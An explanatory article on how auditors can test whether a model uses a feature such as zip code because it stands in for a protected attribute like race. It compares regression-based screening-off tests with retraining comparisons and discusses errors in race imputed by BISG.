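# Does a model use a proxy because it stands in for a protected attribute? Observational and experimental tests compared

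## Capacity, use, and the question of whether one causes the other

Proxy discrimination is the unequal treatment of people through a seemingly neutral feature, such as a zip code, that stands in for an attribute the decision-maker may not use, such as race. The classic example is redlining. After US laws of the mid-twentieth century barred banks and insurers from considering race, many of them refused to serve mostly African American areas instead. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) argues that machine learning has changed the problem, because an algorithm that searches data for anything that predicts an outcome can use a stand-in for race without anyone choosing or noticing it.

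Some papers, including *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), define a proxy as any feature that correlates with a protected attribute. But many features correlate at least weakly with race, and many of those predict an outcome for reasons that have little to do with race. An auditor who finds zip code in a lending model therefore needs to know specifically whether the model uses zip code because it reveals race. Two tests, one observational and one experimental, try to answer that question. Both rest on distinctions that Tschantz drew in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) while sorting out the many existing definitions.

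### A lending example

In supervised learning, an algorithm learns to predict from examples with known outcomes. For example, a lender's records of past loans contain each borrower's features, which the lender knew at the time of the application, and an outcome, which is whether the borrower later defaulted. The algorithm searches these records (the training data) for patterns that link features to outcomes, and produces a model. The lender can then use the model to predict a new applicant's outcome from their features.

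T is the protected attribute, here race, and P is the possible proxy, here zip code. X′ is everything else the model receives, such as income and repayment history. Y is the outcome, with Y=1 for a default, and Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the model's prediction of Y. The model is a function m, with Ŷ = m(P, X′). T is not an input because the lender has withheld it.

These five symbols let us distinguish two similar-sounding claims that, as Tschantz observes, involve the same variables. The claim that zip code is a proxy for race in lending describes how P relates to T. The complaint that a credit model uses zip code as a proxy for race also describes what the model does with P.

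### Capacity

The capacity of a proxy P is how well it predicts the protected attribute T in a given population. Zip code has high capacity for race in a city where nearly everyone in one zip code is Black and nearly everyone in the next is white, but it has none in a city where every zip code has the same racial mix.

A variable's capacity to stand in for a protected attribute is a matter of degree, and how large it appears depends on the measure used. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, looked for proxies in the Adult dataset, which holds records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. They used mutual information, scaled from 0 (two variables are independent) to 1 (they are interchangeable). A person's relationship to the householder scored 0.271 for sex, the highest score in their table but far below 1. Yet the value "Husband" covers 19,715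 men and one woman, and "Wife" covers 2,328 women and three men. The score is low because it averages over all values, including ones like "Not-in-family", which covers 6,713 men and 5,870 women and so reveals almost nothing about sex.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, therefore measures a feature by its most revealing value, or range of values, instead of by an average. The test flags a feature if, somewhere in its range, the share of people who belong to the protected group reaches a threshold. A fixed threshold would treat groups unequally. To reach a 95% share, a feature must multiply the odds of membership by 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but by about 614 for a group that makes up 3%. To avoid this, Sharma fixes the multiplier, which is the strength of the evidence, and lets the threshold vary with the size of the group.

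Capacity also depends on who is in the data. Tschantz imagines a feature whose correlation with T is absent in the world as a whole, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. If a firm sells a hiring tool worldwide but employers use it mainly in Atlanta, no one can say whether the feature has capacity without first naming the population. Capacity depends on the other features as well. For example, the language a family speaks at home reveals much more about whether they are immigrants once one knows which country they live in.

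### Use, and the difference between observing a value and setting it

The use of P is how much the model's prediction changes when P alone changes. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives a yes-or-no version, in which P influences the model m if m(p, x′) ≠ m(p′, x′) for some two values p and p′ of P and some setting x′ of the other features. An auditor with access to the model can check this by changing only the zip code on an application and running the model again.

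Comparing applicants from different zip codes answers a different question than editing the zip code on an application. Suppose a model predicts default for everyone below a certain income and has no term for zip code. If 20% of applicants from one area and 55% from another fall below that income, the rate of predicted default differs by 35 percentage points between the areas, even though changing the zip code on any single application would not change its prediction.

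In symbols, Pr[Ŷ=1 | P=1] differs from Pr[Ŷ=1 | P=0], while Pr[Ŷ=1 | do(P=1)] equals Pr[Ŷ=1 | do(P=0)]. The vertical bar means conditioning, which considers only the people who already have a given value. The do() means intervention, which sets the value regardless of what it was before. Conditioning on zip code also brings in whatever is correlated with it, including income, whereas intervening on zip code breaks those correlations. The two agree, as Tschantz notes, when one fixes every input of the model at once, because zip code then gives no further information about the other inputs.

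Some researchers prefer to consider a change in the applicant's life, which is a much larger intervention than editing an entry on a form. Weerts and colleagues illustrate this with a hiring model that gives almost no weight to an applicant's university major and a lot to years of programming experience. Editing only the major on the form barely changes the score. But if the applicant had actually studied computer science, they would have more years of programming experience, and the score would be higher. Use in the narrow sense defined above covers only the effect of editing the entry.

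The narrow sense also distinguishes effects on the model's predictions from effects on actual outcomes. A model can predict more defaults for one zip code even if moving there would not make anyone more likely to default. In that case, the zip code (P) affects the prediction (Ŷ) but not the outcome (Y).

### Capacity without use

A model can receive a feature with high capacity and not use it. Weerts and colleagues point out that a modern algorithm could probably predict skin colour from a photograph of a face quite accurately, but that this does not mean every face recognition system built from such photographs exploits skin colour to anyone's disadvantage. They note that a feature may go unused because it does not predict the outcome, or because other features are more informative and an algorithm with a penalty on complexity leaves out the possible proxy.

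A model can also use a feature without using the part of it that reveals the protected attribute. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that serves four zip codes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. If the bank lends only in the two white ones, it is using zip code in place of race. If it lends in one white and one Black zip code, perhaps because both are suburbs, zip code still has capacity for race and still decides who gets a loan, but the rule does not sort applicants by race. They propose finding the intermediate calculation inside the model that drives the result (here, "is this one of the two suburbs?") and measuring the capacity of that calculation instead of the whole feature's.

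Capacity and use are enough for some purposes, such as the legal test Weerts and colleagues build for what EU law calls direct discrimination. The claimant has to show that a criterion has an "inextricable link" to a protected characteristic and that it significantly influenced the worse treatment they received. Their standard example is *James v Eastleigh*, a British case about a swimming pool that gave free entry to people of state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 therefore had to pay, while women of the same age did not. It doesn't matter why retirement age was useful to the council, and the defendant generally cannot rely on a justification.

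This test excludes many lending criteria because it requires a strong link between the proxy and the protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues read the case law as requiring a nearly deterministic relationship, as when a claimant would have reached retirement age but for being a man. The link between zip code and race is much weaker. With a link this weak, finding that P has capacity and that the model uses P does not establish whether race has anything to do with that use.

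### Capacity-induced use

Prince and Schwarcz's definition of proxy discrimination is meant to close that gap. A neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group counts only if it is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because of that disproportionate effect. Tschantz recasts the idea as capacity-induced use, meaning that P is used because it has capacity.

Capacity relates P to T, and use relates P to Ŷ. Capacity-induced use is a relation between the two, and it holds when capacity causes use. Separate evidence for capacity and for use does not amount to evidence for this causal link, just as proof that a driver was tired and proof that he crashed do not amount to proof that he crashed because he was tired.

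Tschantz extracts a two-step chain from Prince and Schwarcz's account, in which P's capacity makes it useful and its usefulness leads to its use. In redlining, people were responsible for both steps. The firms wanted fewer African American customers, and geography served that aim because it tracked race, so they used geography in their decisions. Prince and Schwarcz call this intentional proxy discrimination.

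With a standard learning algorithm the chain runs through accuracy:

1. P is associated with T, and T is associated with Y.
2. Because of these two associations, P is associated with Y.
3. The algorithm, which never receives T, gives P a role in the model because P improves its predictions of Y.

Nobody at the firm needs to know that T is involved. Prince and Schwarcz call this unintentional proxy discrimination and think it is almost inevitable when T carries predictive information that no permitted feature captures more directly. If the firm removes the obvious proxies, the algorithm will use less obvious ones.

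The link from usefulness to use is comparatively easy to check, because it depends on how the algorithm works, and standard algorithms favour features that improve prediction. The link from capacity to usefulness is harder to check, because it is a fact about the population and inspecting the finished model will not reveal it.

Prince and Schwarcz illustrate the definition with a life insurer whose pricing algorithm charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns to improve African Americans' access to genetic testing for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Membership is very probably a proxy for genetic risk. People who join are relatively likely to have a family connection to these cancers, which is presumably why membership predicts claims.

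Membership also correlates with race, and the higher prices would fall disproportionately on African Americans. But Prince and Schwarcz think the insurer is probably not using membership as a proxy for race. They expect membership to predict claims just as well among people of the same race, and to stop predicting them among people with the same genetic predisposition. So a model's use of a single feature can be proxy use for one protected attribute and not for another.

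The "probably" depends on Prince and Schwarcz's stated assumption that factors such as income and access to healthcare explain any difference in life expectancy between African Americans and other applicants. If they do, but the insurer's data contain neither, race would help to predict claims, and group membership could capture some of that predictive power. Prince and Schwarcz call this indirect proxy discrimination. In their example, a job calls for tall employees, and an algorithm without data on height may use Netflix viewing habits as a proxy for sex, because sex roughly predicts height. Once the data include applicants' heights, a proxy for sex is no longer useful. Whether P acts as a proxy for T can thus depend on what other data the model receives.

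Adding the reason to the definition ties the word "proxy" to one prediction task, because the test then needs the outcome Y. Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, objects to this. The same feature might be a proxy in a model of default but not in a model of fraud, which is a real nuisance for a lender that wants to screen a long list of features once. For an auditor who asks why a particular model uses a particular feature, though, the restriction seems right, since a feature is only useful for predicting something.

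The reason for using a proxy now matters more under US lending law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) ended liability under that act for neutral practices that merely have unequal effects. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the National Consumer Law Center. The act still forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, which Prince and Schwarcz take to include deliberately using a proxy for race. The rule may not last. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group challenged it in court on 29 October.

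A statistical test cannot establish intent, but it could still be relevant to it, because Prince and Schwarcz allow that discrimination by an algorithm may become intentional once someone knows of it and keeps the algorithm running. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, finds no clear legal test for recognising a proxy and proposes comparing the total proxy power of rival decision tools, which again concerns capacity.

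### Two cases that look alike

The clearest example of capacity and use without capacity-induced use is Tschantz's hypothetical model that predicts sickle cell anaemia from a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin allele. The allele is associated with race, so the test result has capacity for race, and the model uses it. Tschantz finds it odd to call the result a proxy for race, however strong the association, because the allele is much more closely connected to the disease than race is to either the allele or the disease.

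Two invented cases illustrate this contrast with numbers. In both, T=1 for half the population, and P equals T for 90% of the people in each half. In both, Y=1 for 57% of people with P=1 and 33% of people with P=0, an outcome gap of 0.24. The cases differ in how Y comes about.

In case A, Y depends only on T. It equals 1 for 60% of people with T=1 and 30% of people with T=0, whatever their value of P. Prince and Schwarcz suspect this structure in the Facebook group, with genetic risk as T. Among people with P=1, 90% have T=1, so the rate of Y=1 is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.57. Among people with P=0, only 10% have T=1, so the rate is 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.33.

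In case B, Y depends only on P. It equals 1 for 57% of people with P=1 and 33% of people with P=0. The sickle-cell test has this structure, though a real genetic test would separate people far more sharply.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with T=1 | 50% | 50% |
| Share of people for whom P equals T | 90% | 90% |
| Rate of Y=1 where P=1 | 57% | 57% |
| Rate of Y=1 where P=0 | 33% | 33% |
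| Outcome gap | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| What Y depends on | T only | P only |

With enough data, a model trained on P alone will predict Y=1 with probability 0.57 when P=1 and 0.33 when P=0, in both cases. P has the same capacity in each case, and the same use, since changing P from 0 to 1 raises the prediction by 0.24. An auditor who applied only those two definitions would have to treat the cases alike. But P is useful in case A entirely because it reveals T, while in case B it would be just as useful if it revealed nothing about T.

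The tables for P with T and P with Y do not distinguish the cases, but the table for T with Y does. In case A the rates of Y=1 are 60% and 30%, a gap of 0.30. In case B they are 54.6% and 35.4%, a gap of 0.192. So T is more closely tied to Y than P is in case A, and less closely in case B. The psychiatric researcher Helena Kraemer and her colleagues made this comparison part of their definition of a proxy in 2001, and Tschantz thinks it can handle at least some examples like the sickle-cell test.

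Ranking the two associations is too coarse to answer the question in general. When P predicts Y partly through T and partly independently of T, the ranking does not show how much of P's usefulness comes from each route. To find that out, an auditor needs data on T, and can then either hold T fixed or retrain the model on data in which P no longer reveals T.

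## The observational test: holding the protected attribute fixed

To hold T fixed, an auditor compares people who have the same T but differ in P. If zip code predicts default only because it indicates race, it should not predict default among borrowers of the same race. If it predicts default as well within each race as it does overall, its predictive power does not come from race.

The auditor needs records that give T, P, X′ and Y for each person. A lender that withholds T from its model may never have collected it, so the auditor may have to get T from another source. The auditor doesn't need the model, because the test examines only whether P's usefulness comes from its capacity to stand in for T, not whether the model uses P because of that usefulness.

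### Screening off

T screens off P from Y when P tells nothing more about Y to someone who already knows T. In symbols, for every pair of values p and t that occurs in the population,

Pr[Y=1 | P=p, T=t] = Pr[Y=1 | T=t].

Statisticians call this the conditional independence of Y and P given T. It leaves out the other features, which the model also receives. Suppose zip codes differ in income as well as in race. Zip code may then predict default among borrowers of the same race simply because it reveals income, but a model that already has each borrower's income gains nothing from that. To find out where P's usefulness to this particular model comes from, the auditor has to hold X′ fixed too:

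Pr[Y=1 | P=p, T=t, X′=x′] = Pr[Y=1 | T=t, X′=x′].

In the income example, zip code fails the version of the test without X′ and passes the version with it. The auditor should also start by checking that P predicts Y among people with the same X′ when T is left out, because otherwise P has no usefulness to explain.

Holding X′ fixed is difficult when the model has hundreds of features, since hardly any two people will match on all of them. Tschantz describes this problem for measures of capacity, and the same reasoning applies here. An X′ with many features divides people into so many subpopulations that some will show an association by chance. Fitting one statistical model across all of them avoids this, but the result then depends on which statistical model is used.

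Tschantz reads Prince and Schwarcz's account as also requiring that T still predict Y when P is fixed. Suppose, for example, that T is nationality, P is whether a new employee needs a work visa, and Y is whether the employee starts late. Nationality determines who needs a visa, so T screens off P from Y. But if the visa process is the only cause of delays, nationality doesn't predict who starts late among the employees who need a visa. P is then useful for its own sake, but an auditor who checked only whether T screens off P from Y would wrongly conclude that P was useful because it revealed nationality.

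### The test on cases A and B

Cases A and B have no other features, so the auditor only has to sort people by T and P.

| Group | Share of population | Rate of Y=1, case A | Rate of Y=1, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T=1, P=1 | 45% | 60% | 57% |
| T=1, P=0 | 5% | 60% | 33% |
| T=0, P=1 | 5% | 30% | 57% |
| T=0, P=0 | 45% | 30% | 33% |

In case A, the outcome gap between people with different P falls from 0.24 to 0 within each T group, while the gap between T groups is still 0.30 among people with the same P. Both conditions hold, so P is useful only because it carries information about T. In case B, the gap between people with different P is still 0.24 within each T group, and T doesn't predict the outcome among people with the same P.

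All the evidence that separates the two cases comes from the 10% of people for whom P and T differ. In a random sample of 1,000 people, about 50 have T=1 and P=0. The standard error (roughly, how far an estimate typically differs from the true value by chance) is about 0.03 for the overall outcome gap but about 0.07 for the gap within one T group. So the more closely P tracks T, the more data the test requires.

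### Three ways to run it

The most direct method is to split the records by T and look at P within each group. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2007) did this in *Credit-Based Insurance Scores*, a report to Congress on the scores that car insurers calculate from people's credit records. Higher scores went with lower claims within each racial and ethnic group, so the FTC reasoned that scores could not be predicting claims solely as a proxy for group membership. The sample contained too few minority customers to fit a separate model for every group, so the FTC fitted a single model in which the effect of the score could differ between groups but the effects of the other risk factors could not.

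Auditors more often add T to a regression, which estimates a coefficient for each feature:

Y = a + bP + cT + e.

Here b is the difference in Y associated with a one-unit difference in P among people with the same T, c is the difference associated with a one-unit difference in T among people with the same P, and e is the part of Y that the equation does not predict. Further terms can represent X′. In this form, T screens off P when b is 0. A regression pools the evidence from all groups, so it needs less data than separate comparisons, but it assumes that b is the same in every group. If the default rate were 10 percentage points higher for people with P=1 in one group and 10 points lower in the other, b could be 0 even though P predicted default in both. The auditor can guard against this by adding a term for the product of P and T.

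A general conditional independence test drops the assumption that the relationships are straight lines. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) proposes one that works as follows:

1. Predict P from T and X′, using any suitable machine-learning method, and record the error for each person.
2. Predict Y from T and X′ in the same way, and record those errors too.
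3. Multiply each person's two errors together, and test whether the average product is 0.

If P carries information about Y beyond T and X′, people with a higher P than expected will tend to have a higher (or lower) Y than expected. The average product of these two deviations is 0 in case A and 0.0216 in case B. Opposite effects in different groups can still cancel out, as they can in a regression.

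The "hardness" in the paper's title refers to a limit on all such tests. When the features held fixed are continuous, as income is, a test that keeps its false-alarm rate below 5% for every conditionally independent distribution detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time. Every usable test must therefore assume something about the data, and the three-step test assumes that the predictions in its first two steps are accurate enough.

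### Why P's coefficient changes when the auditor adds T

Regression has an advantage over the other two methods, because simple algebra shows how much of P's coefficient comes from T. Take the regression above, and add a second one that predicts T from P:

Y = a + bP + cT + e

T = d + kP + u

Least squares, the standard way to fit a regression, guarantees that e is uncorrelated with P and T, and that u is uncorrelated with P. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

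Y = (a + cd) + (b + ck)P + (cu + e).

The leftover part, cu + e, is uncorrelated with P, so this is the regression of Y on P alone, and its coefficient on P is b + ck. The coefficient on P when T is left out therefore equals the coefficient when T is included, plus T's effect times the slope of T on P.

The slope k measures capacity. When P and T are both binary, k is the share of people with P=1 who have T=1, minus the share of people with P=0 who have T=1. In cases A and B, k is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80.

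| | Coefficient on P with T (b) | T's effect (c) | Slope of T on P (k) | Coefficient on P without T (b + ck) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 |
| Case B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.24 + 0 × 0.80 = 0.24 |

The formula also works with P and T swapped. In case B, T has no effect of its own, but a regression on T alone gives it a coefficient of 0.24 × 0.80 = 0.192, which is the gap between the two T groups.

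Statisticians call this result Cochran's formula. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, explains that David Cox credited it to William Cochran's work of 1938, while Cochran himself credited Ronald Fisher. It holds exactly for any dataset when these regressions are fitted by least squares, regardless of how the data arose. Economists call it the omitted-variable bias formula, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that the "bias" is the product ck. It is a bias to a researcher who wants to know b, but someone auditing a model for proxies wants to know ck, because it is the part of P's usefulness that comes through T. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, used this reasoning to analyse features such as zip codes and credit scores that correlate with prohibited ones. Prince and Schwarcz draw on their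 account.

Because ck is a product, P gains nothing from T unless T predicts the outcome and P reveals T. The FTC checked both conditions before it ran the full comparison. For example, in insurance against damage to other people's property, Asian customers had higher claims than other groups but about average credit scores, so the scores could not have been standing in for being Asian.

When the regressions include X′, c and k describe what T and P add to the other features, so k can be small even for a feature with high capacity. If a borrower's surname and school already predict race almost perfectly, zip code adds little information about race, and its coefficient will hardly move when the auditor adds T. The model may still be relying on race through the surname and school. An auditor who suspects this should test the features jointly.

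The derivation covers only linear regression. *Long Story Short* (2021) extends it to models in which the other features can affect the outcome in any way, and then to machine learning more generally. The general version also helps an auditor who lacks data on T, because the more the observed features explain the variation in Y, the less omitting T can have changed P's coefficient.

### Partial screening off

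Real features will often fall between cases A and B. Suppose that in a population halfway between them, T raises the rate of Y=1 by 15 percentage points and P raises it by 12. When T is left out, the coefficient on P is 0.12 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.24, the same as before. When T is included, it is 0.12. P keeps half of its predictive power within each T group, so T only partly screens it off. This can still be proxy discrimination under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, which requires only a partial contribution.

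An auditor can report the share of the coefficient that disappears, which is ck / (b + ck). It is 100% in case A, 0% in case B and 50% in the population halfway between them. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, build a decision rule on this share, following Pope and Sydnor and a draft rule from Colorado's insurance regulator. They flag a feature if the change in its coefficient is statistically significant and at least 10% of the original coefficient. Without the minimum, the rule would flag even trivial changes in a large enough dataset. The 10% is their own judgement, and they advise auditors to fix the threshold before looking at the data.

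A test of whether the change is significant should account for the fact that both coefficients come from the same records and tend to err in the same direction. Huang and Hooker show that treating them as independent usually overstates the uncertainty of the difference and so hides real changes. In their data on 34 Illinois car insurers, they found no significant changes with the usual formula and 34 with the corrected one. The FTC dealt with the problem by bootstrapping, drawing 500 random resamples of its data and recalculating the difference in each.

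The share also depends on the scale. For one type of cover, the FTC estimated that customers in the lowest tenth of credit scores posed 1.95 times the risk of those in the highest tenth, and 1.74 times once it controlled for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income. The ratio fell by 11%. But a score with no predictive power would have a ratio of 1, so the excess over 1 is a better measure, and it fell by 22%. On the logarithmic scale, which is natural for ratios, the fall was 17%. An auditor should choose a scale on which losing all predictive power counts as 100%, and report which scale it is.

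The coefficient can also grow when the auditor adds T. If b is 0.30 and c is −0.075, the coefficient without T is 0.30 − 0.075 × 0.80 = 0.24, and adding T raises it to 0.30. Here P's capacity makes it less useful, because what P reveals about T partly offsets P's own link to the outcome. Huang and Hooker's rule ignores the direction of the change, so it would flag this feature along with genuine proxies. The sign of the change is therefore worth reporting.

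A more serious problem with their version is that its regressions predict the price an insurer quotes (Ŷ), not the customer's actual claims (Y). A model's prediction depends only on P and X′, so once a regression fully accounts for those, T explains nothing more, whatever made P useful. In case A, a regression of Ŷ on P and T gives P a coefficient of 0.24 and T a coefficient of 0, as in case B. Adding T can change P's coefficient only if the regression leaves out some of the model's inputs or misrepresents how the model combines them, as is usually the case for outside auditors who can only collect quotes. Their results may show that prices are unequal, but not why P helps to predict claims.

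### Comparing models trained with and without T

All the tests so far, except Huang and Hooker's version, test the data. An auditor can instead train the firm's algorithm twice, once with T among its inputs and once without, and measure how much each model uses P. If both models use P about equally, the model without T uses P for reasons other than T. If the model with T uses P less, the auditor concludes that P was standing in for T in the model without it.

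Morris, Schwarcz and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Do Credit-Based Insurance Scores Proxy for Income in Predicting Auto Claim Risk?*, made this comparison with income as T. They had data on households that bought both car and home insurance from the same US company. They used two measures of income, the median income in the household's neighbourhood and the insured value of its home. They compared the coefficients on the insurance score in models with and without income, and concluded that the score was not a proxy for income.

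With ordinary least squares, training two models and testing the data are the same calculation, because the coefficient on P is also the model's use of P. The two can differ with other algorithms. Ridge regression, for example, penalises the squares of the coefficients, which makes it spread weight across correlated features. Tschantz considers two features that both equal Y exactly. Ridge regression assigns a coefficient of about 1 to either feature alone, but about 0.5 to each when given both. The auditor would find that whichever feature is not protected is a proxy for the one that is. Lasso regression penalises the absolute size of coefficients instead, and may drop either feature more or less arbitrarily.

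The same thing happens to a lesser degree in cases A and B. Suppose the algorithm minimises the average squared error plus 0.05 times the sum of the squared coefficients. Without T, it gives P a coefficient of 0.20 in both cases. Including T lowers the coefficient to 0.06 in case A and 0.168 in case B. That is a fall of 70% in case A, where it should be 100%, and 16% in case B, where it should be 0%. The fall in case B is a real change in what the algorithm does, but it occurs because the algorithm uses T as a partial stand-in for P.

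The auditor trains two models in this test, changing only whether the algorithm receives T. Both training sets contain the same people with the same values of P, and P equals T for 90% of them. Giving the algorithm T makes P's information about T redundant but doesn't remove it. The experimental test also involves retraining, but the algorithm never receives T, and the auditor alters the data so that P no longer reveals T.

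Tschantz therefore treats the comparison as evidence of a separate relation, which he calls substituting: the model uses P because it does not use T. Substituting often accompanies capacity-induced use, but either can occur alone. An algorithm that uses every feature correlated with the outcome may use P because P reveals T, and keep using P after it receives T. Or suppose P and T both predict Y but are unrelated to each other, and the algorithm needs only one of them to reach its target accuracy. If T is cheaper to obtain, the algorithm will use T when it can and P otherwise. Its use of P then depends on whether it has T, even though P reveals nothing about T.

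## Where the observational test misleads

The calculations for cases A and B assumed that the auditor knew everyone's true T and had records for the whole population. Real auditors often have neither. The resulting errors can create a spurious association between P and Y within the T groups, which makes a proxy look legitimate, or hide a real one, which makes a legitimate feature look like a proxy.

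### Errors in the recorded attribute

Suppose the auditor's record of T in case A is right for 90% of people, and the errors are unrelated to P and Y. Some people recorded as T=1 really have T=0, and P helps to identify them. Among people recorded as T=1, 98.8% of those with P=1 really have T=1, compared with 50% of those with P=0. The rates of Y=1 in these two groups are 59.6% and 45%, so a gap of 0.146 remains. The same gap remains among people recorded as T=0. This gap is 61% of the original 0.24, so the auditor would report that 39% of P's coefficient comes through T, when the true share is 100%.

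| Accuracy of the recorded T | Gap left within each recorded group, case A | Share of the original 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 99% | 0.025 | 10% |
| 95% | 0.095 | 39% |
| 90% | 0.146 | 61% |
| 80% | 0.200 | 83% |

In case B the gap stays at 0.24 however inaccurate the record is, because T adds no information about Y once P is known. So random errors in T can make a pure proxy look legitimate, but they don't make a feature like the one in case B look like a proxy.

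Holding an inaccurately measured T fixed is usually still better than ignoring T. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (2024) traces this conventional wisdom to a 1980 paper by Greenland and notes that later work has proved it only under certain assumptions.

Collecting more data makes the problem worse because the auditor becomes more confident of the wrong answer. The spurious gap in one recorded group is about 2.5 standard errors with 1,000 people and about 8 with 10,000. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated regressions that control for imperfectly measured variables. The rate of false findings that a feature adds something of its own was highest in large samples, approaching 100% in some cases.

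An auditor who knows the error rates can undo the damage with simple arithmetic. Take 1,000 people with P=1 in case A. The record puts 820 of them in T=1, of whom 489 have Y=1, and 180 in T=0, of whom 81 have Y=1. If N₁ people really have T=1 and N₀ have T=0, then

820 = 0.9N₁ + 0.1N₀ and 180 = 0.1N₁ + 0.9N₀,

which gives N₁ = (0.9 × 820 − 0.1 × 180) / 0.8 = 900. The same formula applied to the people with Y=1 gives (0.9 × 489 − 0.1 × 81) / 0.8 = 540. The corrected rate is 540/900, or 60%. Repeating the calculation for people with P=0 also gives 60%, so the gap disappears, as it should.

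The auditor can estimate the error rates from a sample of people who have stated their own T. Without such a sample, the auditor can try a range of plausible rates and see whether the conclusion changes. *Sensitivity analysis for bias due to a misclassfied confounding variable* (Nab, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) develops an analysis of this kind for medical research. Here it would show that a 10% error rate in the record is enough to explain the whole remaining gap, so P could still be a pure proxy unless the auditor can rule out that many errors.

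### Race imputed from names and addresses

US rules generally bar lenders from collecting applicants' race outside mortgage lending, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, explain. Auditors therefore often estimate it. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts from the racial breakdown of people with a given surname and updates it according to where the person lives:

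Pr(race | surname, area) ∝ Pr(race | surname) × Pr(area | race).

For example, suppose that half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and that Black people are four times as likely as white people to live in a certain area. The odds that a resident of that area with this surname is Black are then 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. In an area where the ratio is reversed, the probability is 20%. If the auditor assigns each person their most likely race, two people with the same surname get different labels because of their addresses.

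A variant called BIFSG also uses first names. Xin and colleagues compared its labels with the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. It labelled 32% of Black voters as white, and 22% of the people it labelled as Black were white. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, used records of more than 38 million voters in six states. BIFSG was right for over 90% of white voters and about 77% of Black voters, but for 65% of Asian men and 55% of Asian women. Much of the difference between the sexes arises because many women take the surname of a husband of another race.

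Other comparisons also found high error rates for BISG. In *STRATA*, Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025) found that it labelled 28% of non-white voters in three states as white. Their own model, developed at the company aequumAI, reduced this to 17.8%. In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023) studied small-business borrowers and found that BISG made more than twice as many errors as correct identifications when identifying Black borrowers. At such error rates, most of a pure proxy's outcome gap could survive the test.

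Because BISG uses addresses, its errors also depend on zip code, which may be the feature the auditor wants to test. *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records* (2023) reports that BISG is most likely to label members of minorities as white if they live in wealthy, highly educated areas. The simple correction does not work for errors of this kind. Suppose that in case A the recorded T is still right for 90% of people overall, but for 95% of those whose P matches their T and only 45% of the rest. Then 910 of the 1,000 people with P=1 are recorded as T=1, and the formula above gives an estimate of 1,012.5 out of 1,000 who really have T=1.

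The direction of the bias also becomes hard to predict. Xin and colleagues gave each North Carolina voter the average car insurance premium for their zip code, age and sex. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' by self-reported race, but $3.42 higher by BIFSG's labels. Random labelling errors would have reduced the difference to $1.71. But the actual errors, like the premiums, varied with the racial and economic make-up of zip codes, so an auditor who holds such a label fixed is partly holding zip code fixed too. In Greenwald and colleagues' data on loan applications, BISG understated the difference. Black applicants' approval rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than other applicants' according to BISG, and 2.3 points lower when the researchers classified race from photographs.

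Sharma proposes a correction for imputed attributes when measuring capacity, but warns that it fails if the auditor tests zip code using race imputed from geography. The best fix is to obtain self-reported race for a random sample and measure the error rates separately for each value of P. An auditor testing a geographic feature can also impute race from names alone. These labels will be less accurate, but their errors will depend less on zip code.

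*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) offers a more elaborate method, BIRDiE, which corrects estimates of how outcomes differ by race. It assumes that surname does not predict the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. Dasanaike shows that marriage can violate this assumption. Women who share a surname with a partner of another race differ politically from other women of their own race, and BIRDiE nearly doubled the estimated gender gap in party support among Asian voters.

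### Algorithms that share weight between features

Training the firm's algorithm with and without T can mislead even when the auditor knows T exactly. In Tschantz's example of two features that both equal Y, any two coefficients that sum to 1 give perfect predictions, so the penalty alone determines which pair the algorithm chooses. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squares, which is 0.5 for an equal split and 1 when one feature gets all the weight. Lasso penalises the sum of absolute values, which is 1 for every split where both coefficients are between 0 and 1.

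Ridge regression makes each feature look like a proxy for the other. Neither more data nor direct comparisons between people would show which one is the proxy, because everyone has the same value for both features. Tschantz notes that making that decision takes domain knowledge.

When P and T differ for some people, the auditor can repeat the comparison with a weaker penalty. Cutting the penalty from 0.05 to 0.005 changes the fall in P's coefficient from 70% to 95% in case A and from 16% to 3% in case B, much closer to the true values of 100% and 0%. The comparison then describes more accurately why P is useful, but it no longer tests the algorithm the firm uses.

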